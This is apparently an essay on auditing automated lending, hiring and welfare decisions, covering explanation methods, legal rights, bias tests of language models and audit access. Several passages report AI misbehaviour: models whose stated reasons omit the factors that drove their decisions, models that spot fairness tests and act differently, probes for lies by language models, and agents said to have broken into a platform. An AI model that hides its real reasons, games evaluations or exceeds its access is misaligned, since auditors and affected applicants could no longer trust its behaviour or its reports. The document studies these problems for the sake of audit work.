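The lender's rule is simple, so anyone can see why the explanations differ. With a complex model, even specialists may not know which explanation to trust. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often found that methods disagreed about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another. The researchers also compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86 per cent of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

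Later studies of credit data found partial agreement between explanation methods. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors but ranked them differently. LIME's top factor, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP. A lender that told applicants only its main reasons could therefore put home ownership first or leave it out, depending on the method. *XALIGN* (2026) found similar patterns across three methods for loan length and size, but the methods did not always agree on the direction or strength of a factor's influence. It treats agreement as a sign that an explanation is not a quirk of one method, but not as proof that the explanation is correct, and an auditor should not conclude much more than that.

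An explanation can also misdescribe the model, by accident or on purpose. This matters for hiring tools that use language models, which can write reasons that look like a record of how they decided. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested seven language models released in 2025 on job, loan and university applications, changing one characteristic at a time. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. When changing the applicant's religion reversed the decision, only 12.4 per cent of the model's responses cited religion as a reason.

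In hiring, the effects that models did not mention were about 3 to 5 points, and those of sex and race favoured women and Black applicants. About a third of the effects across all three tasks had confidence intervals that included zero, so some may be due to chance. Still, the general finding that models can leave out factors that affect their decisions is a serious problem for an auditor who relies on the reasons a model gives.

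### Explanations from an interested party

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations of complex models cannot settle a dispute when the party providing them has an interest in the outcome. Being able to choose among several explanation methods helps engineers debug their own model, but it also lets a lender facing a discrimination claim pick whichever explanation protects it. The lender can also choose the settings, the reference group and even the model, since several models may be equally accurate. Each choice is defensible on its own, so a judge has no correct explanation to compare with the lender's.

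In one test on a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, there were more than 100 different counterfactuals to choose from for every applicant. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for a second model that had reached the same decision.

Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner to ignore the explanations and test the decisions. Checking whether an explanation matches the system requires the ability to submit cases to it, and an examiner who can do that can compare the groups directly. This argument is convincing for claims of discrimination, where the explanation of one decision could never be enough, but less so for other complaints. For example, an auditor can resubmit the rejected applicant's file with an income of 32,000. If the lender's system still rejects it, the lender's advice to her was false, regardless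 of what other explanations it could have given. Bordt and colleagues also expect much of their criticism not to apply to models simple enough to understand directly, such as the lender's rule.

Outsiders who cannot submit cases are in a much weaker position. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who sees only a random sample of decisions and their explanations. Many explanations describe how a model behaves for people similar to one applicant, so the auditor can check them only if the sample includes other similar people. The paper proves that the more narrowly each explanation applies, the more decisions the auditor needs.

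The number of decisions needed to check an explanation soon becomes impractical. If an explanation applies only to people who match the applicant on 20 independent yes-or-no facts, each true of half the population, it covers about one person in a million. A sample of 10,000 decisions would probably contain nobody else to check it against. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the auditor needs more access to the model. The proof applies to LIME but not to SHAP.

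*XAudit* (2022) presents a more favorable view of explanations as an aid to auditors. In its experiments, explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries an audit needed. But it leaves incorrect explanations to future research, so an auditor can count on this reduction only if there is already good reason to trust the auditee.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The main issue in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) was what an explanation must contain under EU data protection law. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it gave her, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good.

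An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the data used, the formula, and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

The Court held that people subject to a solely automated decision have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company cannot satisfy this by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It must make clear which personal data it used, even if the system is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the agency's account differed from the result of the actual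 profiling, it had to explain how it had reached that result.

The duty to identify the data used would help against the lender with separate thresholds for men and women, because it would have to disclose that it had considered the applicant's sex. The duty would help much less if the lender produced a similar disparity by using postcodes, because the applicant would learn only that it had considered her postcode.

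The word "actually" means that the explanation must by law be true, but the Court did not require the agency to give CK the other people's scores that would have let her check it. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court ruled that this blanket exclusion violates EU law. The compromise seems sensible, since the authority can examine material that the company would never publish, but it protects people only if the authority has the staff to compare that material with the system's records.

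### Contesting a decision without an auditor

Defenders of disclosure reasonably reply that an explanation can help someone even if it proves nothing about the system as a whole. The Court similarly saw the main purpose of an explanation as letting people give their side and contest the decision. Suppose the rejected loan applicant learns that the lender counted a debt of 12,000, when she has already repaid 3,000 of it. Her true margin is 21,000, so she qualifies, and she can prove it from the figures and the rule without an auditor.

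Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, support part of this reply. They show that standard explanations, even combined with sound common sense, can reveal only that a model makes mistakes about someone similar to the applicant. For example, an explanation might imply that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances. That suggests a fault in the model, but her own rejection may still be correct. They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision:

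- **Incorrect data**, such as the outdated debt.
- **Relevant facts that the system did not consider.** A student whom software accuses of cheating might produce earlier drafts of her essay.
- **Conflicting predictions from equally good models.** If a lender trains 100 models by the same process and 35 of them would approve the applicant, at least 35 must be wrong about her, whichever answer is right.

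The third kind of evidence is weaker than the other two, because 65 models would still reject her. It is a good reason for a person to review the case, but hardly a reason to reverse the decision automatically. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU data protection law already gives people rights to all three kinds. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling clearly supports access to one's own data, but it does not mention alternative models.

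Other applicants accept the decision and want to know how to succeed next time. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account who is refused a loan and learns that she would have got it with $14,000. She saves for two years and applies again. But the explanation was true of a 32-year-old with her previous income, and a complex model may reject her because she is now 34, or because she has saved more than $14,000.

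One proposal is for lenders to issue a card with each explanation, stating how far the advice holds. In an example based on a simple model trained on German data, the card advises the applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. It also states that any higher amount would work, and that opening a checking account or changing jobs could invalidate the advice. An auditor with access to the model can test each of these claims.

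Contesting a decision still takes persistence. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but she was still trying to get that ruling enforced when the Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years later. Few people would persist that long over a phone contract. Disclosure without an audit is most useful for mistakes that a company can correct quickly, such as an outdated debt, and least useful when the company denies making one.

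## Audit methods and the access each one needs

A clean audit result is reassuring only if the auditor would probably have found a fault had there been one. Whether this fourth premise holds depends on what the auditor does and what the auditee lets them see. The table compares six common methods.

| Method | Access needed | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review and interviews | Policies, contracts, internal test reports, staff | Recruiters reread borderline rejections, as the policy requires | The tool scores women and men alike |
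| Analysis of past decisions | Application log with outcomes and group data | Last year the tool passed women at 0.7 times the men's rate | The tool's response to sex caused the gap |
| Paired tests | Ability to submit résumés | Changing the name changed the decision | Nothing else in a résumé puts women at a disadvantage |
| Wider black-box querying | Ability to submit many varied résumés | The tool marks down employment gaps in the kinds of résumé tested | No untested kind of résumé triggers a fault |
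| White-box inspection | Code, parameters or internal activity | The model infers race and uses it | Recruiters treat the applicants it passes fairly |
| End-to-end study | Records and staff from every stage | Women drop out mainly at shortlisting | The software caused the loss, if the records don't separate it from staff decisions |

### Documents and past decisions

In a document review, the auditor lists what the law or the employer's own policy requires, requests the documents that should prove compliance, and interviews staff separately to see whether their accounts agree. The auditor then compares the documents and interviews with a sample of records. For example, if recruiters are supposed to reread every résumé just below the cut-off, the auditor can pick 40 such résumés and check whether anyone opened them.

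Documents also help the auditor decide what else to test. An auditor who learns that the developer never tested its tool on older applicants, for example, knows to check that group first. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for access to documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

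To analyse past decisions, the auditor obtains the application log, checks its total against an independent count, calculates each group's selection rate for each job, and tests whether chance could explain the gaps. This method measures what happened to real applicants more directly than any other on the list. But the men and women in a log also differ in ways other than sex, so a gap doesn't show what the tool responded to. Controlling for experience and qualifications helps only if the employer recorded them.

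### Paired tests of language models that screen résumés

A paired test removes those differences. The auditor makes two copies of a résumé, changes one trait in one copy, submits both, and counts how often the decisions differ. Economists developed the method by sending fictitious applications to human employers, and researchers now use it on language models.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States. For each posting, they created four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

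Only pairs with different answers reveal a gap. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, the white candidate alone got a yes in 953 of 24,024 pairs, and the Black candidate alone in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

If names made no difference, those 1,396 pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test checks this:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

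The other 13 models, all released since 2024, either showed no significant gap or favoured the Black candidate, by up to 3.0 points. Most also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also found slight advantages for women and non-white candidates in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). They suspect that developers' efforts to correct bias in training caused these advantages. That is plausible, but Gao and colleagues had only one model from 2023, which is not enough to establish a general change between generations.

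Other studies have found different results, even for models of similar age. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, a summary by researchers who tested models on about 361,000 fictitious résumés, reports an advantage for women but a disadvantage for Black men. A test that compares Black and white candidates without separating them by gender could miss that disadvantage if gains for Black women offset it.

An auditor who tests a hiring tool with a simplified prompt may clear it even though it is biased under the employer's real prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias with simple prompts that warned against discrimination. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. With the same warnings in place, one model's gap in interview rates grew from 2 to 11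 points in favour of Black candidates. Asking leading commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

The result also depends on what the auditor asks the model and which cues in the résumé the auditor changes. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that varied sex and ethnicity. The male versions got estimates 1.0 to 2.8 per cent higher. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that no model released since 2024 significantly favoured men for interviews. But Keita and colleagues changed wording as well as names, using words such as "empathetic" in female versions and "decisive" in male ones.

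A follow-up with 300 résumés tested male-coded wording separately from a male name, title and pronouns, using four models in two recruiter roles. The wording raised salary estimates in all eight combinations of model and role, while the name, title and pronouns did so in only four. It is debatable whether the wording effect counts as sex discrimination, since a recruiter might reasonably treat "technical lead" as evidence of experience, but an auditor who changed only the name would miss it.

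The choice of comparison can also hide an effect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies and found that some models scored both men and women lower when a name was present, while others scored both higher. An audit that compared only men's scores with women's would miss this effect, which would matter if the tool received some applicants' names but not others'.

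Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the names. They had the models rate applications, accept or reject them, and rank them in groups of four. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the difference between the two could be due to chance.

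The models also identified obvious tests. When four applications differed only in race, the models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time and always ranked the four equally. They also ranked applications equally when only a hobby differed, so the ties may reflect identical qualifications. Either way, such a test does not show how a model chooses between applicants whose qualifications differ, as those of real applicants do. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and the models then called the request a fairness test unprompted only 2 per cent of the time.

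Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether their method could find known bias by planting artificial disparities in the triage rankings and trying to recover them. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but they measured one of 0.10 as 0.08, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22, which is compatible with no disparity. Their finding of no bias is therefore good evidence against large disparities but weak evidence against small ones. Every audit that reports no bias should include this kind of check, because it tests the fourth premise directly.

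These studies don't show that language models generally favour or disadvantage any group in hiring. An auditor of a particular tool should test the employer's own model, prompt, job descriptions and cut-off, and draw conclusions only about those.

### Querying a system and looking inside it

Paired tests are one form of black-box querying. The auditor can also search more widely by submitting résumés that vary in many ways, looking for patterns in the scores, and sending more queries where something looks odd. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access because the developer doesn't have to reveal its code, the same test works on different systems, and nobody can dispute that the outputs came from the system.

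They suggest deciding on further access by treating the audit as a hypothesis test that starts from the law's presumption. If the law presumes that a tool is fair, the auditor must gather enough evidence to reject that presumption, and should get the access needed to do so. If the law presumes that the tool is unfair, the company must show otherwise. They accept that querying can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice.

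Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is inadequate for a rigorous audit. An auditor can test only a small fraction of possible inputs and may miss rare failures. The auditor also can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it, and a developer that knows the test questions can adjust the answers without fixing the fault. With white-box access, an auditor can search efficiently for inputs that cause failures, retrain a copy of the model to see whether harmful abilities resurface, and trace a fault to its source.

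Karvonen and Marks provide a good example of what looking inside can add. They recorded the internal activity of four openly available models (the numbers that pass between a model's layers) as the models read texts about Black and white people. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gave a direction in which the activity differed by race. They then moved the activity for each new résumé to the midpoint between the groups:

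adjusted activity = activity − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

With similar adjustments for sex, gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1.

The same technique helped explain a result that querying alone had left unclear. The models favoured applicants who listed an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. They might have been responding to race or to something else about the colleges. The race adjustment, which Karvonen and Marks had derived from entirely different texts, removed most of the gap, so race is the likelier explanation. The models' written reasons did not help explain the result. In 63 cases where changing the applicant's race or sex reversed one commercial model's decision, its reasoning never mentioned either.

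### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

The debate about access has mostly lacked measurements. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) provided some in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They simulated three audits in which a neural network called a "probe" acted as the auditor. In each audit, they varied how much of the target model the probe could see, how many queries or responses it had, and its size, which they used to measure computing power.

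**Estimating a fairness gap.** Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, pushing some towards large demographic parity gaps and others towards small ones. Each classifier took five inputs, one of which represented group membership. The researchers then trained a probe to estimate the gap, using 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they had measured, and tested it on 253 others. The probe used 4 to 100 queries per estimate and had 500 to 200,000 parameters.

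Enlarging the probe reduced its average error in estimating the gap by 2 to 10 percentage points. Adding queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 points for all but the smaller probes. Seeing inside the classifier reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, so it can be calculated from the outputs alone.

**Detecting false responses.** In this task, a dishonest developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision while looking plausible. Goyal and colleagues used another 1,500 small classifiers. They scored the probe by the chance that it rates a false response as more suspicious than an honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

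With access only to yes-or-no decisions, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score behind each decision raised the probe's score by 0.08, access to the internal layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. With access to more than the decisions, the probe also improved with more queries, up to about 100 per model.

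**Detecting lies by language models.** The probe judged whether replies from four language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, were lies. Access to one internal layer raised its score by 0.13 on average, and further layers added almost nothing. With 100 example replies and one layer, the probe scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 examples and no internal access. With 3,000 examples and one layer, it scored 0.98. The probe averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie it hadn't been trained on, even with full access and the most data.

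The fairness result calls for caution because the classifiers are tiny, their data are artificial, and a real auditor doesn't have a thousand similar models with known gaps to learn from. The finding about computing power may also partly reflect the study's design, since an auditor with enough queries could estimate a parity gap by averaging the outputs for each group, which takes hardly any computing. The researchers measured each gap on the same kind of inputs that the probe received, whereas an auditor's invented résumés may not resemble those of real applicants.

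Still, the results narrow the disagreement about black-box access. Casper and colleagues are most convincing about rare failures and hidden behaviour, which an auditor could easily miss by querying. Goyal and colleagues give auditors who are measuring a difference in selection rates good reason to seek more queries and better data before asking for the model's internals. This holds only if the auditor receives the model's real answers. If a vendor runs the queries and returns a list of passes and rejections, the auditor can't tell from the list alone whether the vendor altered it. The auditor then needs to see more of the model or run the queries on equipment the vendor doesn't control.

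### Companies' objections to access

Companies object to deeper access mainly on grounds of trade secrets, privacy and security. A competitor could profit from a leaked model, and training data and application logs contain personal information. Even query access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used it to extract training data or build cheaper imitations of a model. Casper and colleagues add that criminals could misuse a leaked model. That risk is serious for the most capable general-purpose models but much less so for a résumé scorer.

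Google argued in 2021, while lobbying on the EU AI Act, that methods such as testing inputs and outputs would always verify a system's performance better than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. The fairness experiment gives the claim some support for measuring gaps in selection rates, but the experiment on false responses is evidence against it.

Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard:

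- **Controlled interfaces.** The auditor's analysis runs on the developer's servers, and the model's parameters never leave them. Alternatively, the auditor writes tests using a mock model and mock data, and then submits them to run on the real ones. Some outputs could still let an auditor reconstruct parameters, so a developer needs a way to contest particular requests.
- **Secure on-site review.** Auditors work with the full model at the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.
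- **Legal duties.** Contracts and professional rules punish auditors who leak information or use it for gain, as they do in financial auditing.

They argue that with these in place, auditors need not pose more risk of leaks than the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

On-site review can still leave the company in control. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. That review concerned security, but an employer or vendor could impose similar terms on a bias audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own methods and report what they left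 out and why, including any refusal of access. They also want companies to promise not to train models on an auditor's test questions without consent. Disclosing refusals takes little effort and reveals no trade secrets, so a law could reasonably require it of every auditor.

### Following applicants through the whole process

Even with complete access to a tool, an auditor can't see what people do with its results. In an experiment at the University of Washington, 528 participants chose between job candidates of different races. They showed little bias on their own, but when a simulated AI made biased recommendations, their choices mirrored its bias. An end-to-end study can detect such effects because the auditor maps every stage of the process, obtains records from each, and measures which groups drop out at each one.

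Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, reports an audit of this kind at Barcelona Activa, a public agency that matches job seekers with employers. The audit, published in August by Galdón-Clavell's own firm, Eticas, covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022. The process had seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
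3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and search terms.
4. The analyst searches a commercial platform, TalentClue.
5. The platform returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

Overall, the sexes looked equal. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gaps appeared when Galdón-Clavell compared shortlisting rates for different kinds of job:

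| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0 per cent of the candidates whom the search matched to vacancies but 14.6 per cent of those shortlisted. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the agency shortlisted women at 0.77 times the men's rate. The agency shortlisted non-binary candidates at less than a third of the men's rate, but that figure is based on 285 pairings, about 10 of which led to a shortlist. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce, did not appear in the data. The agency may have failed to reach them, searches may have excluded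 them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

The audit is better at finding disparities than at explaining them. Of the records, 24 per cent lacked the candidate's gender and none included skills or work experience, so some of the disparities may reflect differences between candidates. One person can also appear in many pairings, so if the significance tests treat every pairing as independent, the results look more certain than they are.

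Neither the agency nor the auditor could see how the TalentClue platform matched and ranked candidates. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they used those filters, which search terms they entered, or which profiles the platform left out. White-box access to TalentClue would have revealed its matching rules but not the analysts' choices. A log of each search and the profiles it returned would let a later auditor check whether analysts had filtered out women or older people, without TalentClue having to disclose its code.

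## Whether the system audited is the system in use

An audit describes a system on the dates when the auditor tested it. Anyone who relies on the result months later is assuming the fifth premise, that the system examined is the one in use. This premise can be false even when everyone is honest, because vendors update their models, employers change their settings, and the applicants differ from year to year.

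### What changes after an audit

Some screening tools send each résumé to a language model that another company runs on its own servers. The employer knows the model's name but has no control over what the provider runs under that name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured the consequences by running the same kind of bias audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in total. The models acted as investors. They read a startup's pitch and its founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their universities and in their names, which suggested gender and origin.

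A year after the first round, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn another from the service that Facchini used. The fourth still ran under the same name, but its pattern of bias was significantly different. Every model in every round gave more money to founders from elite universities. In the surviving model, this premium had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size, and the replacement models had different premiums. The first audit would therefore have been right about the direction of the bias but wrong about its size. An elite degree is not a protected trait, but a change that large could easily move an impact ratio across 0.8.

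The providers promised in their documents to give between zero and six months' notice of changes, and in both cases Facchini could check, the provider gave less than it had promised. New York City, by comparison, accepts a bias audit for up to a year. An employer that runs an openly available model on its own computers avoids this problem, since nobody else can change the model.

Vendors also retrain their own models, and an employer who knows only that a model was retrained cannot tell whether its fairness figures improved or worsened. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites research in which retraining on all the data to date led to different patterns of fairness than retraining on only the latest batch.

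A new cut-off can change an audit result even if every score stays the same. Suppose the résumé tool's scores follow a bell curve in each group, averaging 60 for men and 57 for women, with a standard deviation of 10. At a cut-off of 50, the tool passes 84.1 per cent of men and 75.8 per cent of women, an impact ratio of 0.90. At a cut-off of 70, it passes 15.9 and 9.7 per cent, and the ratio is 0.61. An auditor who has the scores can report the ratio at several cut-offs with almost no extra work, so the employer would see the effect before raising the cut-off for a popular vacancy.

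Recruiters can change the outcome too. If the tool passes 200 of 500 men and 160 of 500 women, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.80. If recruiters then review the rejections and pass another 50 men and 10 women, the ratio falls to 0.68 with no change to the tool. Recruiters can also make the outcome fairer. In the recruiting study *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters working alone produced lists of candidates that were fairer to women and men than the AI's lists. The fairest lists came from recruiters who first looked through the AI's recommendations and then searched for more candidates. In the University of Washington experiment, by contrast, people copied a biased recommendation. Auditors can't assume either effect, so they have to measure the final decisions.

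Finally, changes in the world can make an unchanged system more or less fair. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) examines property tax in Cook County, Illinois, where the assessor estimates the value of each home and keeps the estimate for three years. The county had long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. In its southern suburbs in 2017, the ratio of assessed value to sale price was about 27 per cent lower for a home that sold for twice as much as another. That gap shrank to about 23 per cent before the next reassessment because prices rose fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods while assessed values stayed the same.

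The county then introduced a machine-learning model, one area at a time. The model removed about half of the bias against cheap homes in Chicago in 2021, but made no detectable difference in the northern suburbs in 2022 or the southern suburbs in 2023. The old valuations in the north were already fairly accurate. In the south, rising prices had already corrected part of the bias. Prices then stalled just as the new valuations took effect, which left the valuations too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest. An audit of any one of these deployments could have mistaken the effects of the housing market for those of the model.

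Liu points out that laws tie audits to the calendar or to changes in the system, and recommends tying them to movements in the market rather than the calendar. For a hiring tool, the equivalent would be a new audit when the mix of applicants changes sharply, for example after a large local employer closes. This trigger is sensible, but lawmakers would need to specify how large a change requires a new audit.

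### Products assembled from several firms' parts

A résumé tool may combine one firm's parser, which turns the document into data, with another firm's ranking model and filters that the employer sets. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, reviewed research on AI hiring and three laws to see what this does to audits. They conclude that each part can look unbiased when tested separately and still contribute to discrimination when combined with the others. They did not test a real product, so their review doesn't show how often this happens, but invented figures show how easily it can:

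| Stage | Men who get through | Women who get through | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser reads the résumé successfully | 90% | 81% | 0.90 |
| Ranking model passes those it receives | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| Employer's filter passes those that remain | 80% | 72% | 0.90 |
| Whole process | 36% | 26.2% | 0.73 |

Each firm could truthfully report that its part satisfies the four-fifths rule even if the whole process fails it. Parts can also interact in ways that separate tests would not detect. For example, a parser that rejects nobody might record part-time jobs as gaps in employment. A ranking model that penalises gaps might look fair when tested on correctly entered data, but give women lower scores in use because of the parser's mistake.

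The obvious solution is to test the whole system together, but there may be no single firm that can arrange this. The employer usually can't inspect the vendors' models, the vendors know little about how the employer has configured them, and a job platform may hold the applicant data and have no duty to share it. Sharma and Molamohammadi add that vendors may not keep old versions of their models and employers may not record their settings, so an auditor can't always reconstruct the system that rejected someone last year. Contracts also rarely require vendors to keep a tool's fairness stable when they update it. An employer can negotiate for that requirement, and for access to test the combined system, more easily before it signs than afterwards.

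### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam carefully tested Smart Check, a system for assessing welfare applications, and corrected the bias it found, but then discovered a different bias when the system went live. Caseworkers normally decide which applications look suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and they often find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

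Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the Smart Check model and its results through a records request and describes how the model worked. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, but not their sex or nationality, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. The model was trained on past investigations, and more than half of the people in that data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of ordinary applicants.

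The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Other measures gave different results. According to figures published by Lighthouse Reports, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch applicants. But among flagged applicants, a larger share of the Dutch (39.6 per cent) than of the non-Dutch (33.3 per cent) had been flagged wrongly.

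The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

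To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one among people who had warranted investigation, and did the reverse among people who had not. In tests, the new weights nearly eliminated the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. They did not remove the bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, and they widened a gap in error rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

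The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, which represented people on benefits, called on the city to stop it, arguing that it was disproportionate and affected people's fundamental rights. The council did persuade the city to remove some variables, including age.

Smart Check then processed nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot that ended in the summer of 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that the corrected model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem than those that caseworkers had started.

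The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model appeared to outperform the old method, that it wrongly flagged fewer applications, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The published accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

"Inconclusive" and "22 per cent more likely" can both be accurate. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. If the rates were 20 and 24.4 per cent, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between them only about one time in thirty.

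In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project team had wanted about another year to improve it. The city council accepted his decision the following April. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions had been biased in the city's own test.

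Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low for ordinary applicants, but considers the change in bias harder to explain. Its evidence is limited because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

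Whatever the cause, the tests before launch did not predict how the model would treat real applicants, and the city learned this only because it kept measuring. Its public disclosure does not reflect this finding. *Researchworthiness*, the government's public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, marks the system as out of use but, as last changed in September 2025, still states that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

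### What 200 test cases can guarantee

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply through the résumé tool, which passes 50 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women. An auditor checks a random sample of 100 men and 100 women. The standard error of the estimated gap is:

√(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100) ≈ 7 percentage points

The auditor can estimate the gap to within about 14 points, with 95 per cent confidence. This estimate assumes that the tool applies the same rules to the other 1,800 applicants as to the 200 in the sample.

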